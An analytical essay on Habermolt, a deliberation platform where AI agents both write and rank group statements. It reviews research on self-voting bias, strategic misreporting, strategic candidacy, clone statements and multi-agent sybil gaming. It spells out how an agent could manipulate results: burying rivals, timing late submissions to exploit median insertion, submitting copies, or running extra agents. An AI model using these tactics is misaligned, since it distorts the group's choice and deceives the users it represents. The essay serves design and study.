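A number of reviewers acted on this by deliberately giving low scores to direct competitors, The Conversation reports, and reviewers agreed with each other less as a result. The researchers also collected 23,627 ratings of the images from 620 people outside the game. By these ratings, competition had not made the images significantly more creative on average. Reviewers rejected more images under competition, but the displayed ones were no better because good images were among those rejected.

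The game is a fairly pure case of the win motive, because participants were rewarded only for the success of their own images, not for the quality of the exhibition as a whole. Users on Habermolt, by contrast, usually care about what the winning statement says, which gives their agents a reason to let a good rival win. Reviewers in the game marked down their rivals even though they could not review their own images.

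When the same people create and judge work, competition doesn't always push them towards safe, similar work. Balietti and colleagues found that images became more diverse and innovative in the competitive condition. Novelty may be worth less in a deliberation, though, because a new kind of image might succeed by standing out, whereas a candidate statement has to win over people who disagree with each other.

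A later version of the game gives a better idea of when people mark down their rivals. *Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production* (Balietti and Riedl, 2021) analysed 171 participants who played online in groups of nine for 12 rounds. Every group had three exhibitions. In some groups, the exhibitions were identical, and each could accept two images at 250 tokens apiece. In others, the exhibitions were tiered, with the top one taking one image at 500 tokens, the middle one two at 250 each, and the bottom one four at 125 each.

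Balietti and Riedl called a review strategic if it gave a direct competitor less than 0.5 out of 10. Such reviews were about equally common in groups with and without tiered exhibitions. In the tiered groups, though, they were concentrated in the top tier, among reviewers who had submitted their own work there in the same round. A score near zero can be an honest opinion of a bad image, so the count probably includes some sincere reviews. But the images submitted to the top tier were no worse than the others, so poor quality is unlikely to explain the concentration. Reviewers seem to have been more hostile there because the prize was larger.

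Sabotage was easier in the game than it would be under the Schulze method because the game averaged each image's three scores. If two reviewers gave a 6 and a rival gave a 0 instead of a 6, the average fell from 6 to 4. A hostile agent on Habermolt can rank a statement last, but this counts as only one vote against it in each head-to-head contest. Sabotage is most likely to work when the race is close and there is a third statement the agent can exploit, as in the nine-agent example.

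### What models do when they can vote for their own answers

These participants were people playing for money. Language-model agents have no comparable stake unless a developer or user gives them one, but they might favour their own texts anyway. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this by having four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) write answers and vote on them.

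The main voting experiment used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. At each step, an agent could write a new answer or vote for an existing one. A new answer restarted the vote. The agent whose answer won a majority then read the others' answers and votes and wrote the final response. In the standard setting, agents saw labels such as "agent1" instead of model names and could not see how others had voted.

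Even with the names hidden, GPT-5 cast 81.0% of its votes for its own answers. This is not in itself a bias, because GPT-5 answered 84.8% of these questions correctly when it worked alone, so its own answer was usually right. An agent that has worked through a problem and believes its solution should vote for it, unless another agent's reasoning changes its mind. Similarly, an agent that wrote a candidate statement to fit its user's views is likely to rank that statement highly, so the high rank alone is little evidence of whether the ranking is sincere.

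The change when Tian and colleagues revealed the model names is more informative, because the questions and the models' abilities stayed the same. GPT-5 voted for itself more often, at a rate of 88.4%, as did two of the other three models. The group chose GPT-5's answer on 40.9% of questions, up from 29.8%, and chose Claude's and Grok's answers less often.

GPT-5's record on these questions did not justify a larger share of wins. Gemini and Grok were slightly more accurate on their own, at 85.9% and 85.4%. A voter might reasonably trust a model with a good record, but the agents seem to have given GPT-5's name more weight than it deserved. The experiment can't show how much of that came from GPT-5's own votes and how much from the others'.

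Revealing the names also made agreement harder. Ties rose from 28 questions (14.1%) to 46 (23.2%). Ties in which at least two agents voted for themselves rose from 22 to 43, which more than accounts for the increase. Some of these ties may have been harmless, since two agents that voted for their own answers could have picked the same option.

Each agent here voted for only one answer, so if all four voted for themselves, the result was a four-way tie that showed nothing about their second choices. On Habermolt, an agent that puts its own statement first still has to rank all the others, and those rankings help decide the winner. The rise in ties therefore does not carry over directly to Habermolt, though the rise in self-voting might.

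Tian and colleagues also showed agents the votes cast so far while keeping the names hidden. The answer that received the first vote won on 67.8% of questions, up from 54.1%. When the first vote went to GPT-5's answer, that answer won 80.0% of the time instead of 40.0%. Agents sometimes cited an existing majority as a reason for their choice. An author that votes early for its own text could therefore gain more than one vote if others can see the tally. The experiment changed one setting at a time, so it did not measure the effect of showing both the names and the votes.

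Agents did sometimes abandon their own answers. On a question about the distance to a quasar, Claude first chose 6 billion parsecs, noticed that the other agents' calculations disagreed, reworked the problem and switched to 8 billion, which was correct. Three of the four agents ended up choosing 8 billion. Writing an answer evidently doesn't commit a model to defending it, at least when the task has a checkable solution and all the agents are trying to find it. Candidate statements have no correct answer to check against, so an agent that overrates its own statement has less evidence to correct its mistake.

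### Can language models find a profitable misreport?

An agent can vote for its own statement without any strategy, but to bury a rival it has to work out how the other votes will combine. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this in 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model receives its own true preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule, then submits a ballot.

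A program tries every ballot the model could have submitted, at most 120, and records which ones would give the model a better result than its sincere ballot. At least one misreport would help in only half of the elections, so the test can detect both a model that misreports pointlessly and one that misses a chance to gain. The test also uses four different prompts. One requests a sincere ballot, another requests the best result, a third stresses that honest voting matters, and the last describes the model as an expert in voting theory.

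Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have so far published results only for simple strategies, not for language models. A voter who picks ballots at random finds a profitable misreport in 22.0% of the elections where one exists, but also misreports in 92.8% of the elections where nothing can be gained. A model that profited from misreporting in a fifth of the elections where it could would therefore be doing no better than chance, though someone who looked only at its successes might think it was voting strategically.

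The test's five voting rules do not include the Schulze method. The closest is Copeland's rule, which scores each option by its head-to-head wins and, like Schulze, selects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Under Copeland's rule, random ballots succeed 21.7% of the time, and the best misreport improves the result by an average of 1.25 places in the voter's own ranking, so a model that can work out how to misreport can gain from it. However, the main design considers one voter at a time. It would classify the sincere rankings in the nine-agent example as an election with nothing to gain, because none of those agents can profit by misreporting alone.

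Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no earlier peer-reviewed study that measured this ability in language models. The closest work they describe is by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks of other kinds to manipulate votes with limited information about the other voters. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, was easier for the networks to exploit than instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Unlike these trained networks, an agent that has only a prompt about its user's values may never look for a way to gain by misreporting.

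In the negotiations in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the adversary worked against the other agents only because the experimenters had secretly told it to prevent a deal. Its rejections are therefore not evidence that agents turn against rivals without being told to, though a user who runs their own agent on Habermolt could write similar instructions.

In the same study, some agents accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the rate of agreements that left some party worse off than no deal was 67.8% without step-by-step reasoning and 14.7% with it. A ranking that hurts an agent's user may therefore come from poor judgement rather than strategy. A more capable model might serve the user better, but it might also be better at finding profitable misreports.

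### Liking familiar text and familiar names

An agent may also favour its own statement unintentionally. Language models that judge texts often prefer their own output to comparable alternatives, which researchers call self-preference. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes two explanations from earlier work. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues (2025) argued that a model may simply favour text it finds predictable, as its own usually is.

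The difference matters on a platform where many agents run on one model. If predictability is the cause, an agent will tend to favour the style of every statement its model wrote, including those by other users' agents. On Habermolt, where the platform's own agents share a Gemini model, this would give an author little advantage over others whose statements that model also wrote, but it would disadvantage people who edited their statements by hand or whose agents ran on another model. A separate ranking agent would have the same bias if it used the same model.

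Labels can have an effect of their own. Del Giudice and colleagues had groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five families of open models, play two voting games. In one, the group had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, it voted repeatedly on which member to remove. All the agents shared the same goal, and none gained by supporting its own family.

Agents with the same family label tended to agree with one another when they could see each other's labels. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how closely the groups that formed matched the labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The score stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 when labels were hidden. When true labels were visible, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the leadership game and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game.

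The researchers then shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might be labelled Gemma. The groups followed the false labels, and they also formed when the labels were only colours.、The grouping was therefore not caused by similarities in how models of one family think or write. Visible labels also lowered the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

These agents voted for or against each other, not for texts, and they did not see which texts were their own. But "written by you" is also a label, and Tian and colleagues' results suggest that such information can affect votes. A study by Choi and colleagues, which Del Giudice and colleagues cite, is closer to the case of an agent judging its own text. In its debates, agents weighted their own previous answers differently from other agents' answers. The difference shrank when the researchers hid which answers were whose.

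Small preferences can grow when agents see each other's choices. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had six copies of a model compare pairs of answers, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. The copies then discussed their verdicts. Copies of GPT-3.5 leaned towards GPT-3.5's answers. At a low sampling temperature, which makes output less random, this lean became a strong consensus within one or two rounds, and the verdicts matched human judgements less well. With more randomness, the group resisted the bias better. GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

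Okawa explains this with a model from physics. Let m stand for the group's average position, from −1 if everyone supports one answer to +1 if everyone supports the other. In the simplest version, each round changes it according to

m(next) = tanh[β(J·m + h)].

Here h is each agent's initial lean, J is the pull of the other agents' choices, and β is higher when the agents behave less randomly. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When β times J is greater than 1, even a tiny initial lean can lead almost the whole group to make the same choice.

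For example, suppose J = 1, the lean is only 0.05 and the group starts evenly divided. If β is 2, m rises round by round to about 0.97, which means roughly 98% of the group supports the favoured answer. If β is 0.5, m settles near 0.05, which means support of between 52% and 53%. The formula describes very large groups. The change is more gradual in small groups, and Okawa found that mixing different kinds of agent also makes it more gradual.

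This mechanism works only if agents respond to each other's choices, which is a reason to keep rankings hidden until every agent has submitted one. If each agent ranks without seeing the others' rankings, a slight preference for its own text stays slight and affects only its own ranking. Okawa's test of self-preference used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. The more recent models in Del Giudice and colleagues' games responded to labels, but those games did not test whether the models prefer their own writing.

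Habermolt's ranking prompt does not identify the agent's own statement, which probably matters more than any of these tendencies. Suppose a second agent had the same model, memory and opinion but had written nothing. If the model receives only the prompt, both agents would get the same input, and their rankings could differ only by chance. The agent that wrote a statement might still rank it highly because it suits the user or reads like the model's own prose, but the second agent would be just as likely to do so. An agent that a user runs elsewhere could keep a record of what it has written, so comparing it with a second agent that had written nothing would test whether writing a statement changes how it ranks.

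## What can an agent gain by choosing whether, and how often, to submit?

An agent can change the result by submitting a statement that loses. Suppose nine agents have a pool of two statements, A and B, and nobody has yet written a third, C. Three of the users would rank all three A>B>C, three B>C>A, two C>A>B and one C>B>A. With only A and B in the pool, A beats B by five votes to four.

Now an agent whose user likes B best writes C. When everyone ranks all three sincerely, A still beats B by 5–4, but B beats C by 6–3 and C beats A by 6–3. These are the majorities from the burying example, so the Schulze method picks B. The agent has got its user's first choice by submitting a statement that loses, without misreporting anything.

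With the same numbers, an agent can do better for its user by submitting nothing. Suppose C came instead from an agent whose user ranks the statements C>A>B. Submitting C, the user's favourite, changed the winner from A, the user's second choice, to B, the user's last.

### Entering and withdrawing

Economists call this strategic candidacy. In Dutta and colleagues' 2001 model, each potential candidate first decides whether to enter an election. A voting procedure then picks a winner from those who entered, using only the voters' preferences among them. The candidates also have preferences about who wins. On a platform like Habermolt, a candidate is a statement together with the agent that might submit it.

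Dutta and colleagues studied whether a voting procedure can meet two conditions. Unanimity requires that an entrant whom every voter ranks first wins. Candidate stability requires that, when every potential candidate enters, none would prefer the result if they withdrew. They proved that, with at least three potential candidates and no candidates among the voters, only a dictatorial procedure meets both. In such a procedure, the same voter's favourite among the entrants wins whenever all the potential candidates enter, or all but one.

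The original proof is long, but Ehlers and Weymark (2001), in *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*, found a shorter one. Suppose a losing candidate's withdrawal would change the winner from Y to Z. The loser has no vote, so its preferences can't affect how the procedure picks a winner. If the loser prefers Z to Y, it will withdraw, and the procedure is unstable. A stable procedure must therefore give the same winner when any loser leaves. Together with unanimity, this rules out a winner whom every voter likes less than some other candidate. These are essentially the conditions that, by Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, only a dictatorship can satisfy. Ehlers and Weymark needed Grether and Plott's version of that theorem, which covers only large sets of candidates.

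Dutta and colleagues illustrate the problem with three voters whose preferences are a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b. The voters first choose between a and b, and the winner then meets c. If everyone votes sincerely, a wins the first vote and loses the second to c. If the voters are strategic, the first voter, who likes c least, foresees this and votes for b, which then beats c. If c withdraws, only the vote between a and b remains, and a wins it by two to one. So c has a reason to withdraw if c would rather lose to a than to b.

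Sincere voting doesn't make the procedure stable either. In that case, c wins when all three enter, but if a withdraws, b beats c, and a may prefer that result.

### What changes when authors also vote

The theorem for candidates who don't vote applies when some agents write the statements and others rank them. So taking the vote away from authors doesn't stop them from entering or staying out strategically if they care about the result.

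The theorem needs a different unanimity condition when candidates also vote. Dutta and colleagues assume in this case that each candidate likes itself best. If two or more of the entrants vote, the voters can never agree on a first choice, so ordinary unanimity requires nothing. They therefore use strong unanimity, which disregards each candidate's preference for itself. A candidate must win if all the other voters then rank it first.

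The other complication is that candidate stability has two versions. Under strong candidate stability, a loser's withdrawal must never change the result. Ordinary candidate stability allows a change as long as the candidate who withdrew doesn't gain from it. (These are the published names; the 1998 draft uses "candidate stability" for the strong version.) The two conditions are equivalent when candidates don't vote, for the reason in Ehlers and Weymark's proof. But when candidates do vote, a procedure can take into account the preferences on their ballots.

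The impossibility still holds with the strong version. Any procedure that also satisfies strong unanimity has a dictator, who must be a voter and not a candidate. If every voter is a candidate, no procedure satisfies both conditions.

With the ordinary version, some procedures are exceptions. In one example from Dutta and colleagues, the voters are three candidates and one outsider. If only two candidates enter, the outsider picks the winner. If all three enter, the outsider sets the order of a sequence of votes like the one above, and only the candidates vote. A candidate who is the second choice of both others wins whatever the order. If a loser withdrew, the outsider would choose between that winner and someone the loser likes less, so the loser can't gain by withdrawing. If no candidate is the second choice of both others, the outsider can choose the order so that its own favourite wins,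 and a loser's withdrawal doesn't change the result.

This is an odd way to run a deliberation, and familiar rules don't share its advantage. Ehlers and Weymark note that a further result by Dutta and colleagues rules out many common voting procedures, even when candidates vote. The Schulze method also fails in the example with nine agents. The agent whose user preferred C>A>B voted and liked its own statement best, but would still have gained by withdrawing it.

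The assumption that each candidate prefers itself to all others fits an agent that wants to win, or one that wrote exactly what its user wants, but not an agent that wrote a statement at position 7 for a user at position 9 and would rather lose to a statement at 8.

### When strategic entry matters

The theorem shows that every non-dictatorial procedure is unstable for some preferences, but not how often the problem arises. In *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules*, Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is any set of entrants that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, which is a weaker requirement than having everyone enter. In their model, voters are sincere, candidates don't vote, and every candidate knows who would win from each possible set of entrants.

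Whether there is an equilibrium, in which no candidate gains by changing its own decision to enter or stay out, depends on the voting rule. Under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate, and under instant-runoff voting, an equilibrium always exists with three potential candidates but may not with four. The Borda count guarantees one with up to four. If the number of voters is odd, Copeland's rule guarantees one for any number of candidates. In one such equilibrium, the winner is the same as if everybody had entered, and the only other entrants are the candidates it beats head to head. But Lang and colleagues give an example with five candidates in which a series of individually profitable moves, starting with everyone in, never reaches an equilibrium.

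Two of their results cover every rule that picks Condorcet winners, including the Schulze method, which they didn't analyse separately. With four potential candidates and an odd number of voters, an equilibrium always exists. If one potential candidate would beat every other head-to-head, any set of entrants that includes that candidate is an equilibrium, even when groups can coordinate their moves.

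On Habermolt, then, a losing statement can alter the result of a completed, sincere ranking only if the statements in the pool form a majority cycle. If the five users' views lie on a line, the agent for the user at 5 can write a statement at 5, and nobody can then change the result by adding or withholding any other statement. Habermolt's stored rankings could help to show how often real pools contain cycles, although they record what agents submitted, which may differ from what users prefer.

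### Copies of a statement

In the model, each candidate has one place on the ballot. A language model can produce twenty versions of a statement in a minute, so an agent may also have to decide how many to submit.

Voting theorists call candidates clones if every voter ranks them with no other candidate in between. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) point out that clones are especially easy to make when people vote on drafts of a text. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or whether any given candidate outside the group wins. Nicolaus Tideman, who proposed the condition in 1987, recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

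Plurality voting fails this test because clones split their supporters. In an example from Berker and colleagues, 12 voters choose between a, b and c, and a wins with five first places to b's four and c's three. If someone adds a near-copy of a, and two of a's supporters prefer the copy, a drops to three votes and b wins with four. Something similar happened in Canada in 1969, when two cities merged and residents voted on a name. Lang and colleagues recount that the ballot offered both "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead". The vote split between them, and the city became Thunder Bay.

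Under the Borda count, by contrast, submitting copies can help. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by three points to two. An agent then adds a slightly worse copy of B, which every voter ranks just below the original. A first place is now worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. A gets six points from its three supporters, while B gets three points from them and four from its own two. B wins by seven to six, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A platform that used this rule would reward agents for submitting many near-copies.

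The Schulze method is independent of clones, so adding copies of a statement neither splits its support nor increases it. This is an advantage when agents write the statements. Berker and colleagues also show that, if candidates' preferences about each other follow the clone groups, a rule with this property never gives a candidate a reason to stay out of the election.

However, the guarantee doesn't determine which clone wins, and an agent with a win motive cares about that. Berker and colleagues give an example with 15 voters in which b and c are clones. Voters prefer b to c by 8–7, and b wins if c is absent, but if c enters, b and c tie under the Schulze method. Both b and c beat a by 11–4, a beats d by 10–5, and d beats both b and c by 9–6. A chain of strength 9 therefore runs from c through a and d to b, and another runs from b through a and d to c. These chains override the direct vote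 between b and c. An agent that submitted c as a copy of b could then win on the tie-break, even though most voters prefer b.

As a remedy, Berker and colleagues propose treating each group of clones as a single candidate, choosing the best group, and then voting again within it. Their algorithm can adapt almost any standard rule in this way.

It would still rely on recognising clones from the rankings. Two texts that differ by one word are clones in the technical sense only if every agent ranks them side by side. An agent that ranks 30 statements in one pass may well put another statement between them. The guarantee then doesn't strictly apply, even though any human reader would call the texts duplicates.

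### What a late statement gains before anyone ranks it

Habermolt's median rule for late statements creates another incentive. Until agents re-rank, a late statement's position does not depend on its content. The rule places it below popular rivals but above any rival that most agents rank in their lower half.

When the pool holds an even number of statements, this mostly puts a late statement at a disadvantage. If views lie on a line and the number of agents is odd, most agents always rank the current winner in their upper half, so no late statement can displace it until some agents re-rank. That is why the statement at 5 failed at first when it joined a pool of statements at 0, 2, 9 and 10.

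When the pool holds an odd number of statements, each ranking has one exactly in the middle, and a new statement must go just above or just below it. Low and colleagues write that the platform inserts the new statement "at the median rank", which suggests that it takes the middle place and pushes the statement already there down by one. The consequences can be severe. Suppose the pool for the five users holds statements at 2, 5 and 9. The one at 5 is the Condorcet winner. The agent for the user at 10 then adds a statement at 10 and ranks it first.

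| User's position | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 10, 5, 9 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 10, 5, 9 |
| 5 | 5, 2, 9 | 5, 10, 2, 9 |
| 9 | 9, 5, 2 | 9, 10, 5, 2 |
| 10 | 9, 5, 2 | 10, 9, 5, 2 |

The new statement beats the one at 2 by three votes to two, and those at 5 and 9 by four to one. It becomes the group's position at once, although the other four agents haven't looked at it and three of their users would rank it last. The statement at 5 returns to first place only when the agents for the users at 0 and 2 have both moved the new statement down. On a platform where agents rarely revise a ranking, that could take a long time.

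If the platform had inserted the newcomer just below the middle statement, statement 5 would have beaten it by four votes to one. The outcome therefore depends on a rounding convention. Statement 5 was the kind of compromise the platform is meant to find. One user ranked it first and the other four ranked it second, and it was vulnerable because this put it in the middle of most rankings.

An agent with either motive could exploit the rule by waiting until the others have ranked an odd-sized pool. An agent that wants to win could do so even with a word-for-word copy. If it submitted a copy of 5 to the pool of 2, 5 and 9, the copy would enter above the original in most rankings and win, though the group's position would stay the same.

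The rule also undermines the protection against clones. Suppose an agent copies the statement at 2 in the pool of 0, 2, 9 and 10. The user at 2 ranks the originals 2, 0, 9, 10, so the copy enters third, with the statement at 0 between the two identical texts. The platform could avoid these problems by excluding a new statement from the contest until most agents have actually ranked it.

### One person with several agents

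Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could game the aggregation by submitting several agents. Clone independence does not prevent this, because it only covers extra statements, and extra agents also add rankings.

In the earlier pool of statements at 2, 5 and 9, before anyone adds one at 10, the statement at 5 wins. If the user at 10 sends in two more agents with the same views, four of the seven rankings put 9 first, and the statement at 9 beats each of the others by four votes to three. One person has then changed the winner from 5 to 9 without any agent ranking insincerely.

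No rule that counts all rankings equally can prevent one person from gaining influence by using several agents, because three agents for one person submit the same rankings as three people who agree. Separating the roles of writing and ranking wouldn't help either. The extra agents need only rank, and someone barred from doing both could write with one agent and rank with another. A person could also get around a limit of one statement per agent by using more agents.

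Before the vote, the platform therefore has to verify that each agent belongs to a different person. Searching for similar agents afterwards would be a poor substitute, because agents for different users already resemble each other. In the deliberation where 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, a filter for near-identical texts might have removed most of the real participants.

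## What happened when joint and separated roles were compared directly?

Most of the experiments behind the arguments that joint roles could do harm come from other settings. Habermolt's own team ran the only direct comparison. Low and colleagues took ten deliberations from the platform and used ten methods to produce a group statement for each. The deployed method, in which the same agents write and rank, produced the most representative statements of the ten methods. The team had expected it to suffer from the conflict between writing to represent and writing to win.

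This result counts against separating the roles, but the methods differed in much more than who wrote and who ranked the candidate statements, and the agents had little reason to try to win.

### The ten methods

All the methods started from the same opinions and memories. In the simplest ones, a language model read every opinion in a deliberation and wrote one statement in a single call, so there were no candidates to rank. Under the baseline prompt, the model had to state the position that the majority would actively endorse. Under a "be specific" prompt, it had to state the most concrete position the majority supports, including who should do what and by when. Under a "strongest position" prompt, it had to state one that a large minority or a slim majority holds passionately.

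Two methods used the statements and rankings that agents had already submitted on the platform. One was the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses. The other fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each statement a strength, and picked the strongest statement. If one statement has a strength of 3 and another has 1, the model predicts that three-quarters of the agents will rank the stronger one higher.

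Two methods separated the roles. In both, a model wrote 15 candidate statements, the agents ranked all of them, and a Bradley–Terry model determined the winner. One method required the statements to take different policy directions, while the other used the "strongest position" prompt to generate each statement.

In the remaining three methods, the agents again wrote the statements, this time in a simulation. Each agent in turn read the pool so far and added a statement that started from its own user's opinion. The first method chose a winner from the agents' rankings. The second had a model choose the most widely acceptable of the three top-ranked statements, and the third had a model find the statement that was easiest to disagree with. Low and colleagues included the third as a deliberate extreme.

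Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind Habermolt's own agents, did all the new writing and ranking. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the results. To score representativeness, a judge read one agent's memory and opinion, then compared the method's statement with the baseline statement twice, in opposite orders. Low and colleagues counted the agent only if the two verdicts agreed. The score is the share of those agents for whom the method beat the baseline, so the baseline's own score is fixed at 0.50. For actionability, the judges rated each statement from 1, a bare principle such as "We must prioritise ethical AI", to 5, a text that reads like part of a law.

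| Method | Who writes | Who chooses | Representativeness: GPT | Representativeness: Claude | Actionability: GPT | Actionability: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, baseline | A model | Nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One call, "be specific" | A model | Nobody | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One call, "strongest position" | A model | Nobody | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Deployed method (Schulze) | Agents | The same agents | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
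| Deployed rankings, Bradley–Terry | Agents | The same agents | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 15 policy directions | A model | Agents | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 15 strongest positions | A model | Agents | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Own-opinion pool, rankings | Agents | The same agents | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Own-opinion pool, most acceptable | Agents | The same agents, then a model | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
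| Own-opinion pool, most disagreeable | Agents | A model | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Both judges ranked the deployed method first for representativeness and the five methods with newly written pools last. The voting rule mattered little, since the Bradley–Terry model scored only 0.05 lower when applied to the same rankings. Low and colleagues conclude that the handicap they expected from joint roles did not appear. They see the main choice as between representative and actionable statements. The deployed method is best on representativeness, the "be specific" prompt is best on actionability, and the Bradley–Terry version of the deployed method is in between. For each of the other seven methods, one of these three is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one.

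The "be specific" method makes the conclusion about roles less certain. A model wrote the statement and no agent ranked it, so here too the agents did not do the writing. Low and colleagues say that agents do not recognise its statements as their own, which fits the GPT judge's score of 0.26. But the Claude judge preferred the specific statement to the baseline for 87% of agents, close to the deployed method's 93%, and rated it almost twice as actionable. If the Claude judge's assessments are accurate, a group could give up joint roles and get a much more useful text with very little loss of representativeness.

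### What differed besides the roles

The deployed pools had grown over weeks as agents arrived, read what others had written and added what they thought was missing, whereas the system-written pools came from a single round. A separate writer might also have done better if it could have returned to the pool as new opinions came in.

The instructions also differed. Habermolt prompts its agents to seek common ground, whereas Low and colleagues told the separate writer that each of its 15 policy directions should "appeal to a different coalition". They then compared the winner with a baseline statement written to please the majority.

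The example of five users on a line shows how much this can matter. Suppose a separate writer aims one statement at each side and produces statements at 2 and 9. The agents rank them sincerely, and 2 wins by three votes to two. The baseline writer, asked for what the majority wants, produces a statement at 5. The users at 0 and 2 prefer the statement at 2, but the other three prefer the one at 5, so the separated method scores 0.40. It loses because neither of its candidates was in the middle, and the score would be the same if the agents had written 2 and 9 themselves.

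Two of the simulated methods allow a fairer comparison. In both, Gemini wrote a pool, the agents ranked all of it and a Bradley–Terry model picked the winner. When a separate writer supplied the 15 policy directions, the scores were 0.24 and 0.36. In the joint-role version, where the agents wrote from their users' opinions and then ranked the results, the scores were 0.20 and 0.37. The prompts still differed, so joint roles could still have a modest effect in either direction. But if joint roles had made the deployed method representative, the simulated joint-role method should have scored far higher. The request for common ground, or the weeks of additions to the pool, seems a more likely cause.

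Agents that wrote from their own users' opinions did poorly, which doesn't fit the simple line model well. On a line, a pool that contains everyone's exact position also contains the median, which no other statement can beat. But real opinions involve several concerns, and a statement built around one user's main concern probably leaves out what other users care about, even when that user is a moderate.

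A single writer with no rivals was about as vague as the deployed method, so joint roles need not be the cause of vagueness. The baseline prompt had already told the writer to be specific and avoid hedging, but the more demanding "be specific" prompt raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9 without changing who wrote or ranked. Low and colleagues suggest that a platform could keep its present method and add details to the winning statement in a rewrite. Whoever does the rewrite would have the same power as the drafter who turned "better protection" into a policy at 8, unless the agents voted again on the result.

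Despite their findings, Low and colleagues list separate authorship among the changes worth trying soon. Their remaining case for joint roles rests on procedural advantages that don't depend on the scores. When the agents write the candidates themselves, the process stays decentralised and can continue without a central author.

### A contest with little to win

The deployed agents both wrote and ranked the statements, but Habermolt did not reward them for winning. El and Zou, by contrast, had trained their models on an audience's choices. Some users may have given their agents different instructions, but Low and colleagues did not measure this. Their test therefore covers an arrangement in which a conflict of interest could arise, but there is little sign that one did.

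The ranking prompt also hid which statement an agent had written, and a recent experiment suggests that this matters a good deal. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave agents an argument against their position and changed only the label on its source. Fewer agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. When it was labelled as the agent's own earlier contribution, 81% to 93% switched, depending on the model. The agents may have been trying to stay consistent, or they may have read the label as an instruction. Either way, a platform that shows agents which statement is theirs can't assume that Habermolt's result applies to it.

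The representativeness score might have been higher if the agents had been trying hard to win. An author that wants to win looks for a text that most agents will prefer, and the score measures how many agents prefer the text. When the agent for the user at 9 wrote 6 to defeat a statement at 7, it made its own user worse off but the users at 0, 2 and 5 better off. A judge comparing 6 with 7 would have scored the change at 0.60, an improvement. The comparison of joint and separated roles could have revealed harm to the group as a whole, but detecting harm to the authors' own users would require scoring each author's user separately.

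### Would users agree with the judges?

No user took part in Low and colleagues' scoring, which is a serious gap in a test of representation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared language models' judgements with those of 4,500 people. Each person wrote an opinion on a public question, rated a model-written summary of other people's opinions, and compared it with another summary. Language models then did the same rating and comparison from the same opinions. The correlation between the models' judgements and people's was never above 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The best figures for representativeness ratings were around 0.30 to 0.35. Agreement was lower overall for comparisons between two summaries, which are closer to what Low and colleagues' judges did.

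Part of the gap may come from ordinary differences between people, since only one person judged each item. Low and colleagues also pooled verdicts over many agents, which cancels some random error. But pooling does not remove a bias that affects every verdict, such as a preference for certain wording. The difference between 0.26 and 0.87 for the same statements suggests that at least one judge had a strong bias.

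Low and colleagues did guard against one such bias. In an earlier version, the GPT judge's win rates varied widely depending on whether GPT or Gemini had written each statement, so they used Gemini for all the new text and added the Claude judge. The precaution is less complete for the deployed statements, because users who run their own agents can choose any model, including one related to a judge.

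A more basic problem is that the judges compared each statement with a memory and an opinion that an agent had written. If the agent had misunderstood its user, a statement that matched the misunderstanding would still count as representative.

### The model's view in place of the user's

The opinions give some reason to suspect this. Those that agents wrote from memory were more alike (0.745) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.649), so Low and colleagues suspected that the model's default views were making them similar.

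They checked two other explanations for the similarity. If it came from one model's habits, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, should have written more varied opinions. Their average similarity was 0.747, almost the same. If the agents simply knew too little about their users, longer memories should have made the opinions less similar. But across 772 opinions, those from agents with longer memories were slightly more similar to the others (correlation 0.15). In the deliberation where 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words ("Technical safety governance is"), all but one of the agents had a memory of reasonable length.

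Still, the similarity scores are indirect evidence. Two opposing opinions on a social media ban can score as similar because they share a subject and much of their wording. Habermolt's prompt also makes the opinions look alike by requiring a clear claim in the first sentence. The 33 interview opinions came from users who cared enough about a topic to complete an interview on it, so they may have held more distinctive views to begin with.

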